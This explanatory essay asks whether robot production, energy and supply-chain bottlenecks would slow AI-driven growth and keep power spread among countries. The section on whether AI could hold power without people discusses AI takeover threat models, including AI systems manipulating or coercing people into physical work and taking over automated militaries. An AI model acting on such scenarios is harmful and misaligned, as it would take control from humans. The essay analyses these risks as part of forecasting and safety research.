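Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, and objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. According to 80,000 Hours, economists usually model AI as a tool that helps workers, and models in which robots fully replace workers almost always produce explosive growth. In one such model, by Epoch AI, a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 leads to growth of 30% a year, which doubles output every 2.6 years.

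Much of the disagreement is therefore about how completely, and how soon, robots will replace people. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The technology worked and the company has grown, but the robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back.

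Binder replies that slow diffusion would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether explosive growth will ever happen, but a rollout of 10 to 20 years would make a very large difference to a forecast of the 2030s.

Binder also considers that robots may be unable to do certain tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes people have the right skills and are in the right places. Lee doubts this, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person in Chile. He thinks thousands of people would not be enough, and that the number needed could be in the millions or even the hundreds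 of millions.

### Energy, materials and permits

The world would not run out of most metals soon. Mining is only about 1% of output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Oil is a tighter limit, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy using solar power and batteries would double in about 1.5 years and one using nuclear power in 1.4, compared with 0.9 for one using fossil fuels before depletion.

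Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could eventually power 100 trillion robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. But power plants need a lot of capital, so energy output would be among the slowest things to grow in the early years.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If capital produces new capital at a rate k, and each new factory takes L years to start working, then

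g = k · e^(−gL).

With k = 1 and a half-year delay, g is 0.70. Doubling k to 2 raises g only to 1.13, because more of the economy's capital is tied up in unfinished factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that production methods redesigned for robots could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, but this assumes that permits take no time.

Permits could slow growth in two ways. If approval takes two years but companies can apply in advance, the wait mainly delays the start, because companies spend little money before approval. A limit on the number of approvals is much more serious. If a government allowed the same number of new power plants every year, energy output would rise by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling.

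### The doubling time with weaker robots

The payback formula shows how much the result depends on Davidson and Hadshar's assumption about control. The table keeps the price at $100,000, half of it for the factory, and changes only what the robot can do. Help costs $20 an hour and takes up 8% of the robot's working time, as at Weave's laundry.

| Robot's ability | Value of work per year | Doubling time |
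|---|---|---|
| Twice an average worker's speed, day and night | $240,000 | 1.6 years |
| Same, with help 8% of the time | $230,000 | 1.6 years |
| Same, but idle half the time because it can do only half of the tasks | $120,000 | 2.3 years |
| A third of an average worker's speed | $40,000 | 4.2 years |
| A third of the speed, half of the tasks and help 8% of the time | $15,000 | 7.7 years |

The model of the whole economy is much less sensitive to robot speed. If robots work at a third of human speed, each job needs three of them, so the robots cost three times as much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years when robots and computing cost ten times as much, so tripling the cost should raise it to only about 1 year. The effect is small because most of the capital is in buildings and machinery, and adding robots is relatively cheap. This holds only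 if the robots can work side by side, as they can when packing boxes but not when loading a single machine.

Tasks that robots can't do have a larger effect, because they limit how many times output can double. If people have to do a share h of the work, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/h before workers run out. That allows one doubling if people do half of the tasks, 4.3 if they do one in 20, and 6.6 if they do one in 100. AI-directed labor could raise these limits by making the remaining workers more productive.

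The need for frequent help sets a similar limit. If robots run 120 hours a week and need help 8% of the time, one person working 40 hours can look after about four of them. Those four robots do the work of 25 people at twice human speed, but of only four at a third of human speed. Slow robots that often need help could therefore raise output about fourfold before all available workers were busy helping them.

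The other inputs mostly change the doubling time by a factor of two or less. Consumption raises it from 1.2 to 2.2 years, and replacing fossil fuels with solar power raises it from 0.9 to 1.5. Unlike these inputs, the share of work that still needs people could lengthen the doubling time from a year or two to several decades. This is particularly true of work in mines, power plants and factories, because those industries have to grow for anything else to double.

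## Whether physical bottlenecks keep power spread out

A country whose AI is a year ahead of everyone else's still needs factories, workers and materials to turn most of that lead into wealth or military power, and many of these are in other countries. This is the main argument that physical bottlenecks will keep the world multipolar. AI might design a better robot in an afternoon, but a new factory takes at least six months to build even in China, and physical output would probably take a year or more to double. Meanwhile, rivals can buy the new robot and take it apart. The companies that supply its gears and motors can also demand something in return, such as a share of the profits or access to the AI.

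If physical bottlenecks keep power spread out, no state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), examines whether a country could gain this advantage without attacking anyone, by growing faster than all the others combined. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

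### An equation for outgrowing the world

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. But if economies can build their own workers, growth may speed up as they get larger. Davidson represents this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly growth accelerates. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the equation has to fail before then, but the larger economy approaches its limit first.

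Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and a rival with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. When 90% of the time to the leader's limit has passed, the leader's output is 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600. The rival's is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, because its kY₀t is two-thirds as large, so the leader has 86% of the total. At 99% of the time, the outputs are 6,000 and 118, and the leader has 98%.

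Getting that far ahead requires extremely fast growth. Once 99% of the time has passed, the leader is growing 100 times as fast as at the start. If it began at 30% a year, its economy would then be doubling about every eight days, whereas the earlier estimates of the doubling time for robot factories were closer to a year.

A speed limit makes a large difference to the result. In this example, the rival reaches any given size 20 months after the leader. If both economies accelerate until they reach the same minimum doubling time and then stay there, the leader's final advantage depends on how many times it can double in 20 months.

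| Shortest possible doubling time | Leader's output relative to rival's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 times | 64% |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 76% |
| 6 months | 10 times | 91% |
| 3 months | 100 times | 99% |

If construction and parts keep the doubling time at a year, the leader ends up with about three-quarters of world output, and its rival is still a major power. The result also depends on the leader's initial growth rate. If the leader began at 10% a year instead of 30%, the rival would be five years behind, and yearly doubling would make the leader 32 times as large as the rival. But five years would also give the rival a long time to copy the leader's technology.

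### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The example leaves out trade, which would let smaller countries grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc without it, the United States would, according to the equation, have less than 5% by the time the bloc was 90% of the way to its limit. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest.

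Davidson thinks the leading AI country could reach that size. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. He presumably applies the increase to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, since eight times a 25% share would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

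However, no country makes everything that growth requires. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could negotiate favorable terms by threatening to stop trading. He argues that dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth.

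If breaking off trade cut its output by two-thirds, an economy that doubles every week would recover in about 11 days. One that doubles every year would need 19 months. The cut might also be larger for the leader than for its rival. If the leader's output dropped from 60 to 20 and the rival's only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its advantage. Physical bottlenecks slow growth, so they make breaking off trade riskier and the recovery longer.

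Davidson gives the most weight to the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar models much easier to build, and a government would struggle to keep every exported robot out of foreign laboratories.

Commerce would spread the technology too. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, their systems direct German workers to build robots with existing German machines. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to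 take place outside the US, even if the US has a big lead in AI.

Copying might still be too slow. If the leader's AI did research at 100 times human speed while foreign engineers worked at their usual pace, a product could be obsolete before they understood it. This is most likely if only one country has very capable AI. Rivals with slightly older AI could use it for the reverse engineering, and would gain more time whenever the leader had to wait for a factory to produce its new designs.

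Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely scenario is a group of democracies extending today's export controls on AI chips so that they outgrow authoritarian states. Members might hesitate to join in, because they could later be left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might hold the group together.

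Davidson also considers whether a single company could do it. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before competitors caught up. To pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years. He thinks the scenario is unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and more plausible if AI has first improved itself far beyond human level.

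A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of a vastly larger supply before others caught up. Bottlenecks on Earth would help prevent this only if they lasted until several countries could reach those resources.

### Where the robots are

Bottlenecks spread power only if several countries control the scarce inputs. If a single country controls most of them, the bottlenecks give that country more power, because everyone else's AI depends on its factories.

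China is the obvious candidate. The International Federation of Robotics publishes yearly counts of industrial robots, which Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and Xinhua's Chinese-language service report:

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
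| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

China accounted for 59% of the world's robot installations, about nine times as many as the United States. Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

China also makes many of these robots. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, report that its share of world exports of industrial robots rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024, and that it made most of the humanoids sold in 2025. None of the ten largest industrial robot companies is based in the United States, which imports most of its robots from Japan and Germany. The researchers expect many manufacturers to become dependent on Chinese robots and the Chinese software and services that come with them. They also warn that subsidies give Chinese companies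 a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases.

Building robots outside China is expensive. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a robot arm modeled on the common UR5e costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Even parts labeled "Made in USA" often contain Chinese materials. SemiAnalysis argues that China's advantage would compound once robots build robots, because each generation would make the next one cheaper.

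The price difference matters less for growth if it applies only to robots, because even much more expensive robots slowed growth only moderately in the model of the US economy. A similar gap for buildings, machine tools and power plants would be much more serious. If Chinese industry doubled every year and American industry every 2.2 years, Chinese industry would grow 32-fold in five years and American industry about fivefold.

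China isn't independent either. Chinese suppliers installed 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025 (195,000), but Xinhua reports that installations by foreign suppliers grew faster, by 27% compared with 15%. The United States leads in robot software. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a report for CSET, describes how American companies built the first large robot foundation models and kept improving on them. American startups have also received about half of the roughly $100 billion invested in robotics since 2018, compared with 24% for Chinese startups, though VerWey thinks the total is probably inflated.

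### Parts that one supplier controls

VerWey finds that no country has a complete robot supply chain of its own. Several parts come mostly from one company or country:

| Part | Main supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots | Nabtesco, Japan | Nearly 60% |
| Strain wave gears | Harmonic Drive Systems, Japan | 80% |
| Neodymium magnets for motors | Producers in China | About 90% |
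| Battery cells | Chinese companies | About 80% |

The strain wave figure is VerWey's, and the others come from SemiAnalysis.

Since a robot needs all of its parts, Japan could delay Chinese robot production by withholding gears, and China could delay everyone else's by withholding magnets. In the short run this keeps power spread out, because several countries can stop the others from expanding production. How long that lasts depends on how quickly a country can replace a missing part.

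The Chinese gear maker Leaderdrive shows that replacement is possible but can be slow. SemiAnalysis reports that 14 years after its founding in 2003, Leaderdrive had made more than 100,000 strain wave gears and held 90% of the Chinese market. China buys most of the world's industrial robots, so that share is hard to reconcile with Harmonic Drive's 80% unless the two figures refer to different years or define the market differently. Either way, Leaderdrive became a serious competitor to Harmonic Drive, a Japanese company that had been making these gears for decades. For magnets, SemiAnalysis estimates that a new producer needs 5 to 10 years to reach high volume.

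AI could shorten these times by working out the manufacturing steps that established companies keep secret, but engineers would still have to install furnaces and grinding machines and test the results. If a substitute took even three years while unrestricted industries doubled every year, the country that controlled the part could grow eightfold before its rivals had their own supply. The dependence that prevents sudden dominance could therefore help one country get ahead if it were the only one that could do without the others.

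### Routes to power that need few robots

Davidson deliberately leaves out military force. A country with much better AI might find weaknesses in a rival's power grid, communications or weapons and exploit them with software alone. This would require data centers and electricity, but not millions of robots or years of factory construction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence, if close, threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it.

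Sabotage could also keep power spread out. In Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal Mowshowitz discusses, the threat that rivals would disable their AI projects deters states from bidding for dominance. Large data centers are hard to hide and depend on outside power, so a weaker state might be able to stop a stronger one. The proposal depends on states being able to tell when a rival is close to dominance and act in time.

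Weapons also need far less production than an economy does. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected problems in AI safety, points out that a system able to attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory by itself could be catastrophic even without a robot army. Drones are simpler than humanoids, and factories already make far more of them. The Chinese company DJI has over 80% of the world commercial drone market, according to SemiAnalysis. If a war depended more on drones than on software, the country with the most factories might beat the one with the best AI.

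### Rulers who no longer need workers

Power could stay spread among states while becoming concentrated within them. Rulers today depend on soldiers who follow orders and workers who produce goods and pay taxes. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues that the most dangerous actions currently require cooperation from many people, and that cheap, dexterous robots would remove that need. Davidson describes a small group that stages a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Such a group could also block foreign trade more easily than an elected government could, and doing so would help its country outgrow others.

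Slow robot production offers limited protection against concentrated power, because an army is much smaller than a workforce. A million robots would equal 0.05% of an illustrative 2 billion manual workers, but would match the number of soldiers in a large country. Epoch AI estimates that if demand surged, factories could be making more than a million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Today's humanoids would make poor soldiers, but slow production would not prevent a large robot army for long.

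Robots' need for human help would protect people better, because the helpers could refuse to cooperate. If each robot worked 120 hours a week and needed help 8% of the time, like Weave's laundry robots, a million of them would need about 240,000 full-time helpers. If they needed help only at the rate estimated for Waymo's cars, about one minute in seven hours, the number would fall to around 7,000, not counting repairs. Improvements in reliability that make robots more useful to customers also reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs.

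### Whether AI could hold power without people

AI systems that might try to take power for themselves also depend on human labor. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do that, the AI systems would have to repair their power plants and data centers, mine quartz, make chips, and build the robots that do this work. If they killed everyone before they could do all of it, they would eventually shut down too.

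*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites Cotra for the claim that AI needs self-sufficiency for any lasting takeover, which is broader than her own argument. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it by manipulating or coercing people into continuing to do essential physical work. Slow robotics would therefore delay human extinction caused by AI, but not necessarily the loss of human control.

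Experts disagree widely about how long the delay would be. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee gives a median of 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. One of his reasons is that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. If they all disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that very capable systems could rediscover the rest by trial and error.

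The number of people AI still needs may be a more useful measure than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. Lee expects AI to be able to run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes those people wouldn't tolerate this.

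Competition between states could speed up the loss of the protection that physical bottlenecks provide. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a late stage in which people only get in the way of producing chips, electricity and robots, so removing them would raise output. At that stage, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. Several states might still hold comparable power, but only as long as their AI systems obeyed them.

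### Wide adoption or a compounding lead

History gives a reason to expect a less extreme outcome. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. He argues that a country gains power by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals, and that where it was invented matters less. If AI follows this pattern, a lead in the best models will add little to a country's power unless its ordinary factories, hospitals and farms use them.

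Ding's account doesn't necessarily favor China. In an interview with The Wire China, he argues that the United States is better at spreading key technologies, and Lawfare summarizes his finding that China does much worse at this than people usually assume. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* discusses whether China is catching up.

The robot figures are some evidence that China is adopting robots widely, at least in manufacturing. But a large country can install many robots and still concentrate them in a few industries. The electronics, car and metal industries took 72% of China's new robots in 2025, based on Xinhua's figures. Growth in industries that had few robots before is better evidence of wide adoption. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that installations in Chinese food and beverage factories rose by 86% in 2024, from a low starting point.

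*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a model in which a lead can grow instead of fading. A leader and a follower compete in AI ability, in using AI across the economy, and in computing infrastructure. The lead can compound in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces even better AI.
- **Development flywheel.** Wider use produces data that improve the technology, which leads to wider use.
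- **Hardware moat.** Income from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, which raises income again.

The researcher ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted a decisive advantage when the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40% and 60% of the runs reached that point. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities. The median time to reach a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion was about 10 years, though some runs took only three.

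An intelligence explosion played a part in 96% of the decisive cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached the threshold without one, in a median of about 14.5 years and nearly all through the hardware moat. This suggests that physical growth alone seldom produces dominance. A data loop like the one from deployed robots almost never did so by itself in these runs.

The outcome also depends on how the follower responds. In one set of runs, the follower tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its ability to expand. Even when the follower waited until the income gap was fivefold, these measures prevented over 90% of the decisive cases that came from accumulation, but only 12% of those that came from an intelligence explosion. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. The model covers only income and two blocs, so it leaves out military power and the alliances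 that other countries might form.

Ding's account and the model predict different things about the next few years:

| What to watch | Would favor Ding's account | Would favor a compounding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time before rivals match a new robot or AI skill | Stays short or shrinks | Grows with each generation |
| Access to the best AI | Companies in many countries can buy it | The leader keeps it for its own industry |
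| Where robots work | They spread to food, textiles and small workshops | They cluster in chip, robot and power-plant production |
| Growth after a country falls behind | The follower catches up by copying | The income gap keeps widening |
| Scarce parts | New suppliers appear in several countries | One country makes all of them and limits exports |

The income gap is the most direct test but one of the slowest. Governments publish output figures months late, and people could mistake a gap for an ordinary investment boom for a year or two. The time rivals need to match a new skill would give an earlier warning, and researchers can measure it now by running the same robot tests on each new generation of American and Chinese systems.
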